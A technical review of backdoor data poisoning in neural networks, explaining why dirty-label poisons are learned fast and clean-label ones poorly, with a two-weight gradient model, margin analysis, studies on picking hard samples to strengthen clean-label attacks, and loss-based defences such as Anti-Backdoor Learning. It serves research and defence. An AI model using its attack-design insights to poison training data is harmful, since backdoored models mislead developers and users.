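# How neural networks learn backdoor-poisoned samples, and how far theory can explain it

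## Backdoor poisoning and the facts a theory must explain

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. The network answers ordinary inputs correctly, but it gives the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack. In one of its examples, the network read handwritten digits and the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner of the image. On digits without the trigger, the network's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the backdoor, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack.

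In that work the attacker ran the whole training process. In most later research the attacker can only slip altered samples into a training set, which an honest developer then uses. This is called data poisoning, and experiments have shown several regularities in how networks learn the poisoned samples.

### Training on a poisoned image set

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an image, assigns a probability to each class, and predicts the most probable class. Training starts from random weights and a set of n labelled images. A loss function measures how badly the network does on each image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the image's given label, even if that label is wrong. The gradient of the loss is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss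 fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and takes a small step in the opposite direction. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of images, and one pass through the whole set is called an epoch.

The running example is CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs with ten classes of 5,000 training images each. The trigger is a small black-and-white patch in one corner, similar to the one that *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) adopted from Gu and colleagues. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify images with this patch as "bird", the target class, and 500 training images carry the patch. The poison count m is then 500, and the poisoning rate m/n is 1%.

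Those 500 images can be dirty-label or clean-label poisons. To make a dirty-label poison, the attacker adds the patch to a picture of a frog or a truck and relabels it "bird". A clean-label poison is an altered sample whose label is still correct, which in a backdoor attack means a picture of a real bird with the patch added. The 500 images are 1% of the training set but 10% of the birds. Turner and colleagues give percentages of the target class, so their "6%" is 0.6% of the training set.

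Triggers also differ in strength, which in the theory is a number that multiplies a fixed trigger direction. Turner and colleagues varied something close to it when they changed the brightness of the corner pixels by between 16 units, which is hard to see, and the full 255.

Two measurements describe the result. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test images without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from the other nine classes that the network assigns to "bird". Turner and colleagues use this definition, but the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also includes triggered images of birds. Under the survey's definition, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would have an attack success rate of 10% on a balanced ten-class test set, so rates from different papers are not always directly comparable.

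The term "clean-label" is also used for attacks without a trigger, which causes confusion. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) studied an attack that makes the network misclassify one chosen test image. The poisoned training images have correct labels, and nobody alters the chosen image at test time. The paper still describes that image as gaining a "backdoor" into the other class. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), distinguishes the two kinds of attack by whether the attacker needs access to test inputs. A clean-label backdoor attack needs it because someone has to apply the trigger, but the trigger works on any input. The regularities below concern only backdoors.

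### The residual form of the gradient

The mechanism is already visible in a linear model with two classes. The model has one weight vector w. It computes the score w·x for an input x and turns it into a probability for class 1, p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). With labels y equal to 1 or 0, the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) is

$$L(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big].$$

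The slope of p with respect to the score is p(1 − p). Put that in, and the loss of sample i turns out to have slope p_i − y_i with respect to its score. The score itself changes with w at the rate x_i. Hence

$$-\nabla L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,x_i, \qquad r_i = y_i - p_i,$$

and a step of gradient descent with step size η adds η times this sum to the weights. The number r_i is the residual, the gap between the label and the model's current probability. Each sample pulls the weights along its own input, and the residual sets how hard. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, write the same kind of sum for a wider family of losses, with the slope of the loss as each sample's multiplier.

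A linear classifier with ten classes has ten weight vectors, one per class. A sample's pull on each is again a residual times the input, as *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023) sets out. The residual is one minus the predicted probability for the labelled class, and the negative of the predicted probability for each other class. In a deep network, the same residual appears at the outputs. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) splits a sample's gradient into this output error and the sensitivity of the outputs to the weights. If the sensitivities are similar in size across samples and roughly orthogonal across classes, the length of the error vector alone approximates the size of the sample's gradient.

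This report writes a poisoned input as x_i + αv, where v is a fixed direction of length one and α is the trigger strength. The calculation that follows is the report's own, though it is mostly substitution. It assumes that nothing in any image apart from the patch points along v, which is only roughly true of real photographs because their corners have contents too. Under this assumption, only poisoned samples can move the "bird" weights along v, and each step moves them by ηα times the sum of the poisoned samples' residuals. With all weights at zero, the model gives every class 10%, so the residual for "bird" is 0.9 on each of the 500 poisoned samples and the step along v is 450ηα. Once the model gives "bird" 95% on all of them, the step falls to 25ηα.

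Adding up the steps shows that the weight on the trigger at the end of training equals ηα times the sum of the poisoned samples' residuals over all steps. To explain any backdoor, we therefore need to know which samples still have a residual, and for how long. Once the model has fitted a sample, that sample hardly changes the weights, whichever pattern the model used to fit it. If the model used the trigger to fit the poisoned samples, it has learned the backdoor, but if it fitted them with another pattern first, the weight on the trigger stays about where it was.

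*Gradient Starvation* (2020) names this competition and proves that it can occur. In its toy example, a small network has to separate two groups of points in the plane. When the groups overlap slightly along the horizontal axis, the network uses both axes. When a small margin separates the groups along that axis, the network uses only the horizontal axis, because that feature already brings the loss close to zero and leaves little gradient for the vertical one. Longer training, other optimisers and the common regularisers did not make the network use the vertical axis again. The theorem covers a linearised network with two classes and two coupled features of unequal strength, and shows that making the stronger feature stronger reduces the trained model's response to the weaker one. A trigger may be the stronger or the weaker feature, depending on what else in the poisoned images predicts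 their label.

### Lazy training, feature learning and memorisation

In the linear model, the second factor of each pull is the input, which never changes. In a deep network, that factor is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, which can change during training. Theorists track this gradient through the tangent kernel, the dot product of the gradients for two inputs. The kernel measures how much a training step on one input shifts the output on the other.

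In the lazy regime, the kernel hardly changes, so the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. The term "lazy" comes from *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018). In the feature-learning regime, also called rich, the kernel changes noticeably because the internal features adapt to the data. Under a stricter definition in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), the network has learned useful features only if its kernel becomes better aligned with the task. Small initial weights favour feature learning, though *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) points out that unequal weight sizes between layers can make training lazy even when the initial weights are small.

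The distinction matters because it is far easier to prove results about lazy networks, but laziness may not explain why deep learning works. The 2018 paper already raised this doubt, since its lazily trained networks did no better than some classical linear methods. Backdoored networks show signs of adapted features. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters in their digit network that appeared to serve only to detect the trigger. They found no such filters in their traffic-sign network, but groups of neurons in a later layer fired only when the trigger was present. Neither observation measures the kernel, so both are only suggestive evidence that the features adapted.

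Memorisation means fitting a sample through details peculiar to it. Papers on poisoning often describe networks as "memorising the trigger", but this is a looser use of the word. A trigger shared by 500 images is a common pattern, and it carries over to new images. A large network could instead memorise each relabelled truck by that truck's own details, and so reach zero training loss without learning a backdoor.

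### Four facts to explain

1. Very few poisoned samples suffice. Turner and colleagues planted a backdoor with 75 dirty-label images out of 50,000.
2. Networks usually fit poisoned samples early, while much of the clean data still has a high loss. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, report this for nine attacks, and mention earlier work that found the reverse.
3. Clean-label poisons are much weaker than dirty-label ones at the same count, on the usual account because the network can fit them without the trigger.
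4. The poison count can matter more than the poisoning rate, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found for language models of very different sizes.

Networks learn dirty-label poisons and tend to fit them before the clean images, though neither is obvious in advance. A network that ignored the patch and fit none of the 500 poisons would still have 99% accuracy on the training set. The poisons also look hard to fit. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank, by loss, a training set of 50,000 images that included 100 dirty-label poisons. About 20 of the poisons were among the 300 images with the highest loss, whereas a random 300 would include fewer than one on average.

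The residual formula partly explains this. Poisoned inputs share the component v, so their contributions to the gradient add up along it, whereas those from the individual details of 500 different trucks and frogs mostly do not. But class features also recur across thousands of images, and the formula alone does not determine which pattern grows faster. Nor does it determine whether the number of poisoned samples, m, or their share of the training set, m/n, matters more. Gu and colleagues write the training loss as a sum over samples, so the gradient contribution along v grows with m. Turner and colleagues write the loss as an average, so the same contribution grows with m/n. Whether the number or the share governs the outcome depends on how many training steps the network takes and how large they are.

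### The finished model and the training path

Explanations of these facts rest on two kinds of result, a classification that is again this report's own. A theory of the finished model starts with a trained network, such as any network from some class with low loss on the poisoned set, and derives properties it must have, such as the capacity for a backdoor or an error on triggered inputs that stays below some bound. A theory of the training path follows the weights step by step from their starting values.

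The first kind of theory can largely answer whether a backdoor is possible, but it has trouble answering whether training will produce one. A network that has learned the patch and a network that has memorised 500 images of trucks and frogs both have zero training loss, so a theory based only on the loss cannot predict which one will result. Soudry and colleagues point out more generally that the training objective has many global minima, and that the optimisation algorithm determines which one training reaches.

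Their own theorem gives a case where the path of training can determine which solution it reaches. On data that a linear model can separate, gradient descent on the logistic loss turns the weights towards the separator with the widest margin, from any starting point. Late in training, only the samples closest to the boundary still contribute, because the residuals of all the others are negligible by comparison. Convergence is extremely slow. The loss falls like 1/t after t steps, but the distance to the limiting direction typically falls only like 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. Because real training stops after a finite number of steps, even a correct description of the limit may fit a real network poorly.

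Only a theory of the training path can predict some things. One is whether the network fits clean or poisoned samples first. Both may have a loss near zero in the finished network, with no trace of which came first. Others are the training step at which the attack success rate starts to rise, what the network would have learned if training had stopped early, and whether it matters if poisoned samples arrive bunched together or spread out during training.

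A theory must also explain how backdoors fade. Souly and colleagues poisoned a language model with three different mixtures of clean and poisoned data, each of which brought the attack success rate close to 100%, and then continued training on clean data alone. The backdoors weakened at different speeds, and one that weakened faster than another at first was later the stronger of the two. With only three runs, they draw no general rule. The attack success rate was practically the same for all three when clean training began, but the weights must have differed in some way that governed the later decline.

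## Why a trigger under a correct label is learned poorly: the explanation of 2018 and 2019 and its tests

The weakness of clean-label poisons has the oldest explanation of the four facts, and the design of the first backdoor attack already suggests it. In their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger to each copy and gave it a new label. They kept the originals in the training set under their old labels. Each original and its copy differed only in the trigger but had different labels, so the network could fit both only by using the trigger. The triggers sat in a corner that was dark in every clean image, so no clean image contradicted the rule that the trigger changes the label.

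The network learned the rule almost perfectly. Gu and colleagues ran 90 attacks with the single bright pixel, one for each ordered pair of digits, and in each attack at most 0.09% of the triggered test images failed to get the attacker's label. In another attack, the network was trained to label every triggered digit as the next one up, such as a 3 as a 4. It failed to do so for 0.56% of the triggered images, while an ordinary network mislabeled 0.50% of the clean ones.

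Dirty-label poisons on CIFAR-10 need not have an exact twin in the training set, but a truck with the patch and the label "bird" still looks like thousands of trucks labeled "truck". The network can learn to predict "bird" for it only from the patch or from details peculiar to that image.

### The same trigger with correct labels

Turner and colleagues tried the obvious way to hide the attack, which was to put the patch on images that already belonged to the target class and leave their labels unchanged. The attack had worked with 75 images when the labels were changed, but with correct labels it was ineffective below 300. Even with 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes.

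Turner, Tsipras and Mądry gave this explanation in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of that work from 2018. They argued that the network does not need the patch, because it can classify these images correctly by learning what birds look like. They added that the patch is easy to ignore during training because it appears in only a small share of the images. Rarity cannot be the main reason, though, because the dirty-label attack works with just 75 images, an even smaller share.

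*A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) gave much the same explanation, but its results were more favorable to the attacker. The trigger was a faint brightness ramp across the whole image of a handwritten digit. It was added to between 20% and 40% of the images of one digit, roughly 1,200 to 2,400 images, or 2% to 4% of the training set. At 20%, the attack success rate was 77% when the target was the digit 2, but only 23% when it was 4. At 40%, the rate ranged from 69% to 91% over the four target digits reported. Below 20%, it dropped quickly. A clean-label backdoor is therefore possible without otherwise modifying the images, but it takes many more poisoned images, and its success depends heavily on the target class.

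Barni and colleagues also made the ramp stronger at test time than in training. With 40% of the 4s poisoned, increasing the strength from 30 to 80 brightness units raised the attack success rate from 69% to 92%. In their traffic-sign experiments, too, the trigger often changed the prediction only when it was much stronger. The networks had evidently learned to associate the trigger with the class, but too weakly for it to outweigh the features of an ordinary image.

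### Making the image's own features less useful

If the explanation is right, a clean-label poison should work better when the image is harder to classify. Turner and colleagues tested this by altering target-class images before adding the patch, keeping the changes small enough that a person would still agree with the label. One method used a generative model (a network that produces images) to blend each image partway towards another class. The other used adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes computed to make a separately trained classifier misclassify the image.

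Both methods helped, and larger changes helped more. With adversarial perturbations, 75 images gave an attack success rate above 50% for half of the target classes. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 92% with data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images) and 87% without it.

They also measured the training loss in one attack, which used 300 perturbed car images. Throughout training, the loss on these images was similar to or lower than the loss on clean images, but it stayed high when they removed the patch. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the success rate alone, because it shows that the network fitted the poisons through the patch. However, the attacker had deliberately made these poisons hard, so the result does not directly show what happens with ordinary images.

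Adversarial perturbations worked better than blending, although both make images hard to classify. The 2018 version attributes this to how much weight the network has to give the trigger during training. A blended image is blurry and has few features of any class, so the network can fit it with only a weak link between trigger and label. An adversarially perturbed bird contains features of some other class, and the network can fit it only by giving the trigger enough weight to overcome them. The trigger needs that weight at test time, when it has to outweigh the features of an ordinary frog or truck.

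Turner and colleagues tested this idea by adding random noise to dog images before adding the patch. A little noise improved the attack, but a lot spoiled it. They conclude that the poisoned image must be hard to classify but still contain a meaningful signal.

### A model with two weights

The following example is the report's own. It reduces the argument to two numbers, so that one can see how much of it follows from gradient descent alone. There are two equally common classes, the target class with label y = +1 and the other class with y = −1. The model's output is

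$$f = a\,s + b\,t,$$

where s is the class signal, +1 in a clean image of the target class and −1 in a clean image of the other class, and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The model predicts the target class when f is positive. Training starts from a = b = 0 and minimises the average logistic loss. Write p for the poisoning rate m/n, and

$$r(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{z}}$$

for the size of the residual on a sample whose output favours its label by z. It is 1/2 at z = 0 and shrinks as z grows.

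A clean-label poison has s = 1, t = 1 and y = +1, so its output is a + b. A dirty-label poison has s = −1, t = 1 and y = +1, so its output is b − a. A gradient step then pushes the two weights in proportion to

$$\text{clean-label:}\quad \Delta a \propto (1-p)\,r(a) + p\,r(a+b),\qquad \Delta b \propto p\,r(a+b),$$

$$\text{dirty-label:}\quad \Delta a \propto (1-p)\,r(a) - p\,r(b-a),\qquad \Delta b \propto p\,r(b-a).$$

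At the start every residual is 1/2, so the push on b is p/2 for both clean-label and dirty-label poisons. In the first step, the network therefore learns the trigger equally well in both cases, and the difference arises only because a grows.

Under clean labels, a helps to fit the poisons as it grows, so r(a + b) shrinks and the push on b weakens. Since b is never negative, r(a + b) is at most r(a), and the push on a is therefore at least r(a + b). The push on b is p times r(a + b), so b gains at most p times what a gains at every step and never exceeds p·a. The output on a triggered image from the other class, b − a, is therefore at most −(1 − p)a, and the attack fails throughout training. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the trigger cancels at most 1% of the class signal.

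Under dirty labels, the model becomes more wrong about the poisons as a grows. Their residual rises above 1/2 and stays there until b overtakes a, when the attack starts to succeed. In a numerical solution of the equations with p = 1% and a step size of 1, b overtakes a after a little over 600 steps, when both are near 5. After the same number of steps in the clean-label case, a is about 6.4 and b is about 0.06.

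The small positive b fits Barni and colleagues' finding that the attack worked better when they strengthened the trigger at test time. If the trigger is made k times as strong, the output for the other class becomes k·b − a, which is positive for a large enough k. Turner and colleagues found the same for their perturbed poisons when they trained with a faint patch and tested with the fully visible one. In every case where the faint patch had succeeded more than 20% of the time, the visible one succeeded almost always. But the example overestimates how much stronger the trigger must be. At p = 2%, the bound requires k to be at least 50, whereas Barni and colleagues needed less than a threefold increase.

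### The largest-margin limit

Because a linear rule separates the data, the theorem of Soudry and colleagues implies that the weights turn towards the largest-margin solution if training goes on indefinitely. This solution is the shortest weight vector that gives every training sample an output of at least 1 in favour of its label. The theorem covers linear models without a constant term, such as this one.

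To include the remedy of Turner and colleagues, let the poisoned samples keep a class signal s anywhere between −1 and 1, always with the trigger and the target label. The largest-margin solution then minimises a² + b² subject to

$$a \ge 1 \quad\text{(clean samples)}, \qquad s\,a + b \ge 1 \quad\text{(poisoned samples)}.$$

For a given a, the cheapest b that fits the poisons is 1 − s·a. Inserting this into a² + b² gives a convex function of a whose slope at a = 1 is 2(1 − s + s²). That is positive for every s, so making a larger than 1 never pays, and the solution is

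$$a = 1, \qquad b = 1 - s.$$

A triggered test image from the other class has class signal −1, so its output is −1 + b = −s. The attack succeeds in the limit exactly when s is negative, that is, when the poisoned images look more like the other class than like their own.

| Poisoned samples | s | a | b | Output for a triggered image of the other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean-label | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1, attack fails |
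| Class features erased | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, undecided |
| Features point to another class | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5, attack succeeds |
| Dirty-label | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1, attack succeeds |

The two middle rows reproduce the 2018 argument. Erasing the image's features forces the model to use the trigger, but only with as much weight as it gives the class signal. Features of the wrong class force it to give the trigger more weight than the class signal. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, uses the margin preference to explain why separating rules found by gradient descent often work on new data. The preference is therefore not a flaw of training, although it makes the model learn the backdoor when the training set is poisoned.

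The poisoning rate does not appear in the table because, in the limit, only the kinds of sample present affect the result. A single dirty-label poison would therefore be enough. This makes it less puzzling that very few poisons suffice, but it does not predict how long training takes, which can be a long time. At p = 1% and step size 1, the attack with s = −0.5 starts to succeed only after roughly 13,000 steps, about twenty times as many as the dirty-label attack needs.

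With erased features, the table's limit of 0 is misleading because it is the output divided by the length of the weights, which grows without bound. The actual output settles near −log((1 − p)/p), so the model gives a triggered image from the other class a probability of about p of being in the target class. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the model predicts the correct class with about 99% confidence.

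Soudry and colleagues prove that, for almost all data sets, the weights stay within a bounded distance of a straight path in the largest-margin direction. The exceptions are data sets in which some sample sits exactly on the margin without influencing the solution. The ordinary clean-label case is one of them, because the poison's constraint a + b ≥ 1 holds with equality at (1, 0) but could be dropped without changing the solution. Here b grows without bound, but only like log log t after t steps, while a grows like log t, so the trigger's share of the total weight still goes to zero.

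### Poisoning only the hard images

The explanation predicts that an attacker should do better by poisoning the images that are hardest to recognise than by poisoning random ones. This can be tested without changing the images except to add the trigger. Some pictures of birds, for example, are hard to recognise as birds and so have a weak class signal. If the signals differ among the poisoned samples, the largest-margin solution of the example becomes b = 1 − s_min, where s_min is the smallest of those signals, because the trigger must make up for the weakest one.

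Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Wicked Oddities*. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by difficulty, measured by the length of the error vector, as in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*. They then poisoned 10% of one class with a sinusoidal pattern from Barni and colleagues, and varied how hard the poisoned images were. The attack success rate was higher when the poisoned images were harder.

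In the main experiments, the attacker has no access to the other classes and so cannot compute that error. Nguyen and colleagues instead measured how far each image lies from the rest of its class, using features from a network pretrained on other data. In one CIFAR-10 class, this distance had a correlation of about 0.5 with the error measure. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, when they poisoned 5% of the target class. The victim was a ResNet-18, a common image network, and the last column gives results for two pretrained networks.

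| Data | Trigger | Random images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 30.8 | 86.2 and 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended image | 28.9 | 44.6 and 47.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sinusoid | 50.3 | 76.4 and 81.7 |
| Traffic signs | Patch | 5.7 | 10.4 and 6.8 |
| Traffic signs | Blended image | 36.4 | 39.4 and 42.6 |
| Traffic signs | Sinusoid | 47.6 | 54.9 and 51.8 |

The effect is large on CIFAR-10, especially for the patch, but small on the traffic signs, where the patch hardly works. This may be because distance in the features of a network trained on everyday photographs is a poor measure of how hard a traffic sign is. It may also be because 5% of the target class is only 0.19% of the traffic-sign set, compared with 0.5% of CIFAR-10. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

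The column for random images is a problem for the two-weight model, which predicts no success for ordinary clean-label poisons. Here 250 random images with a patch reached a success rate of 30.8%, and 63.2% when the victim was another network, VGG19. Turner and colleagues had found the attack ineffective with similar numbers of poisoned images. Differences in how success is defined may explain a little of the gap, since Nguyen and colleagues count all attacked test images, which could include some from the target class. The rest presumably comes from differences in network, training and target class. A random sample also contains a few hard images, which may be enough if success depends on s_min.

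The same reasoning may explain why the attack got worse at high noise in the experiment of Turner and colleagues. The example can't produce that decline if all images share one s, because it then predicts that the attack steadily improves as noise removes the class signal. But if light noise makes some dogs look like another class, those images have a negative s and the attack improves. Heavy noise pushes every s towards zero, and that advantage disappears. This is only a conjecture, because nobody measured s in those images.

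Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, ran a wider test on text. They tested 48 configurations, combining four kinds of classifier, three two-class data sets (two of film reviews, one of hate speech) and four kinds of trigger, such as an inserted sentence or a biblical style. In each configuration, they poisoned 2% of the training set, all from the target class. A separate classifier, a fine-tuned BERT (a pretrained language model), ranked the texts by the probability it gave to their correct label.

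The attack success rate averaged 0.422 with random selection and 0.677 with selection of the lowest-probability texts. Some of this gap probably comes from failed training runs. Random selection scored exactly zero in six configurations. Clean accuracy in those runs was 0.860 every time on the hate-speech data and 0.499 on a two-class task, so the classifier seems to have learned little or nothing. Selection of the lowest-probability texts had one such run. Without these seven configurations, the averages are 0.49 and 0.69 by this report's own calculation, so the advantage shrinks from 0.26 to 0.21 but remains substantial.

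Kirci and Gursoy also tried texts that the ranking classifier got barely right (probability just above 0.5) and texts that it got barely wrong (just below). In the example, the sign of s decides whether the attack can succeed in the limit, so the barely wrong texts should do better. They did slightly worse, with an average of 0.531 against 0.552. Either the sharp threshold is an artefact of the example, or the comparison is uneven. A classifier fitted to the same texts may misclassify only a few of them, which would leave fewer barely wrong texts to use as poisons.

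The other comparison is between pretrained and untrained models. For the three pretrained models, averaging the published results gives 0.37 for random selection and 0.70 for the hardest texts. For the LSTM, an older type of text network trained from scratch, the averages are 0.58 and 0.61, so selection hardly mattered. Ranking the texts with an LSTM did not change this in the settings tested. A plausible explanation is that a pretrained model already has good features for the class and fits ordinary texts almost at once, which leaves little residual error to drive learning of the trigger. An LSTM has to learn those features first, and in the meantime even ordinary poisoned texts lead it to learn the trigger. For images, Turner and colleagues found that data augmentation improved their attack, provided that the trigger survived the flips and crops. They made a related conjecture that a harder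 learning task encourages the network to rely on the trigger.

Neither selection study measured residuals or tracked the weights, so they support the account only in that the success rates match its prediction. Hard images of a class may also resemble images of other classes, so a trigger learned on them may work better on those classes. The results would be much the same under either explanation.

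### What two weights leave out

The example assumes that the class signal and the trigger signal are fixed inputs from the start. A deep network has to learn to detect both, and how quickly it learns each one affects which reduces the residual first. The example also cannot represent a trigger whose effect depends on the class, as in the attack of Gu and colleagues that shifts every digit by one. With two classes, that trigger would swap them. No choice of a and b can do this, because b would have to be both greater than a and less than −a.

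The example also leaves out noise, so the model cannot memorise a hard poisoned image by its individual details. Real training sets also contain hard images without a trigger. The two-weight model could not fit a clean bird with a negative class signal, whereas a deep network usually can. The example therefore covers only the competition between two shared patterns, which is a simple effect related to gradient starvation, and not how the trigger competes with memorisation.

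With several classes, a single number s is not enough. A perturbed bird may look like a plane, but the trigger must also overcome the features of frogs, trucks and six other classes. The two-class example also assumes that the classes have exactly opposite signals, so images of the other class help teach the model the target class's signal. Real networks may lack this help. If an attacker poisons the entire target class, p is 1/2 in the example and b is still at most half of a, so the model still classifies clean images of that class correctly. But Turner and colleagues found that networks trained this way relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified the whole target class without it.

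The largest-margin theorem does not strictly apply to the experiments either. Barni and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and Soudry and colleagues note that Adam leads to a different limit. Turner and colleagues used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and a penalty of fixed size generally moves the solution away from the largest margin. The bound b ≤ p·a holds at every step, so it does not depend on the limit, but its derivation requires plain gradient descent on these two inputs. The bound also does not cover clean-label attacks that use feature collision or gradient matching, where the attacker shapes the poisoned images to act on the network's internal features or its gradients.

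## Loss curves of poisoned samples, measured from 2021

The result in the two-weight example depends entirely on the residuals of the poisoned samples, which a researcher can record during training if they know which samples are poisoned. Recording the loss works just as well, because a sample's loss and residual fall together. An untrained network with ten classes has a loss of about 2.3 on every sample, which corresponds to a residual of 0.9. A loss of 0.05 corresponds to a residual of about 0.05. From 2021 on, several groups published separate loss curves for clean and poisoned samples.

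### Nine attacks on one network

Li and colleagues trained a WideResNet-16-1, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, using a poisoning rate of 10% and no data augmentation. They plotted the average loss of the clean and the poisoned images. In all nine cases the poisoned loss fell much faster than the clean loss during the first few epochs. For six attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. The three slower attacks were the sinusoid attack of Barni and colleagues and two that work on the network's internal features.

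Li and colleagues conclude that networks learn stronger attacks faster. The three attacks learned most slowly do have the lowest success rates of the nine, at 99.5%, 99.1% and 88.5%. But eight of the nine rates are above 99%, so the ranking depends mostly on tiny differences. A better test keeps the trigger the same and changes only the number of poisoned samples. With the *BadNets* patch trigger at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, the loss on poisoned samples fell faster at higher rates.

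They explain this by saying that the backdoor is an easier task than the clean one. CIFAR-10 contains many hard images that take a network several epochs to fit, whereas the trigger ties one pattern to one class. They add that a successful attack has to be easy to learn, since otherwise the attacker would need far more poisoned samples. If that is right, the regularity is partly a selection effect, because attackers design triggers that networks learn quickly and researchers mostly test attacks that work.

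The curves also compare average losses. Hard clean images keep the clean average high even if the network fits thousands of easy clean images as fast as the poisoned ones.

### How the defence uses the gap

Li and colleagues built a defence on the gap. The obvious way to use it is to discard the samples with the lowest loss early in training. To test this, they trained normally for 20 epochs on data in which 10% of the images carried the patch, then selected the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. On CIFAR-10, only 26% of the selected images were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. The share was 21% on a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and 89% on traffic signs.

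Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore keeps the gap open. For the first 20 epochs, training lowers a sample's loss as usual while it is above 0.5, but raises it when it drops below. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the label a probability of about 61%. This keeps the loss of clean images near 0.5, while the loss of poisoned images, according to Li and colleagues, falls too fast to be held there. With this change, the 1% of images with the lowest loss were all poisoned on all three data sets.

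The network then trains on the full set for 60 epochs. In the last 20 epochs, the defence raises the loss on the isolated images and lowers it on all the others. The isolated images are only a tenth of the poisons, but all the poisons share a trigger and target class, so unlearning the link between the two on the isolated images weakens it for the rest. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to 3%, and the average over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.7% to 7.7%.

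### Learning curves without a time axis

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, use the word "learning" in a different sense. Their curve follows a weight β that training gives to the poisoned samples, from 0 (ignore them) to 1 (count them like the others). For each β, training runs to the end and gives the weights

$$w^*(\beta) = \arg\min_w \; L_{\text{clean}}(w) + \beta\,L_{\text{poison}}(w) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

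The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The backdoor learning curve is the loss of w*(β) on triggered test samples, plotted against β. If the curve drops at small β, the poisons need little weight in the training objective to plant the backdoor. The curve does not show in which epoch the network fits them.

The steepness at β = 0 follows from the fact that the gradient of the objective is zero at the minimum and must stay zero as β grows. Differentiating this condition gives

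$$\left.\frac{dL_{\text{trig}}}{d\beta}\right|_{\beta=0} = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trig}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{poison}},$$

where L_trig is the loss on the triggered test samples and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the objective, which measures its curvature. This is a sum of influence functions. An influence function estimates how the loss on one test sample would change if one training sample counted slightly more, without training the model again. Here the sum runs over all pairs of a poisoned training sample and a triggered test sample. Cinà and colleagues define the backdoor learning slope as −2/π times the arctangent of this derivative, so that it lies between −1 and 1 and a value near 1 means fast learning.

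The formula also shows why regularisation should help. The next step is this report's own and assumes, as before, that clean images have no component along the trigger direction v. The clean loss is then flat along v, so the only curvature in that direction is the 2λ from the penalty. As β increases from zero, the "bird" weight along v grows at a rate of α/(2λ) times the sum of the poisoned samples' residuals. For given residuals, doubling λ halves the rate. The penalty affects the class features less because the clean images support them.

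Experiments by Cinà and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained linear classifiers and support vector machines on pairs of classes from three image sets, with 1,500 training images per pair. The curves were steeper with weaker regularisation, more poisons, and larger or more visible triggers. Some settings gave high clean accuracy and a low attack success rate, though fewer did so when triggers were larger or more visible. For nonlinear support vector machines, these settings had strong regularisation and a smooth decision boundary. In linear models that learned the backdoor, the weights grew, and on handwritten digits the largest new weights were in the corner with the trigger.

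The slope is less useful for deep networks, where influence estimates are unstable. Cinà and colleagues instead compared training with β = 0 and with a small positive β. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 for 10 epochs on ten ImageNet classes. Near its upper limit, the slope hardly distinguished a weak backdoor from a strong one. With β = 0.01, it was 0.9955 at poisoning rates of both 5% and 15%, but the attack success rates were 42% and 88%. More epochs and a larger network also raised the success rate, which reached 81% at 5% poisoning for a ResNet-50 trained for 50 epochs.

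### Gradients of clean and poisoned samples

Loss curves show that the network fits poisoned samples quickly, but they don't explain why. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, also measured the gradients. It trained a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with the patch, blended-image and sinusoid triggers. In most runs the poisoned loss fell much faster than the clean loss, and it fell faster with higher poisoning rates and stronger triggers.

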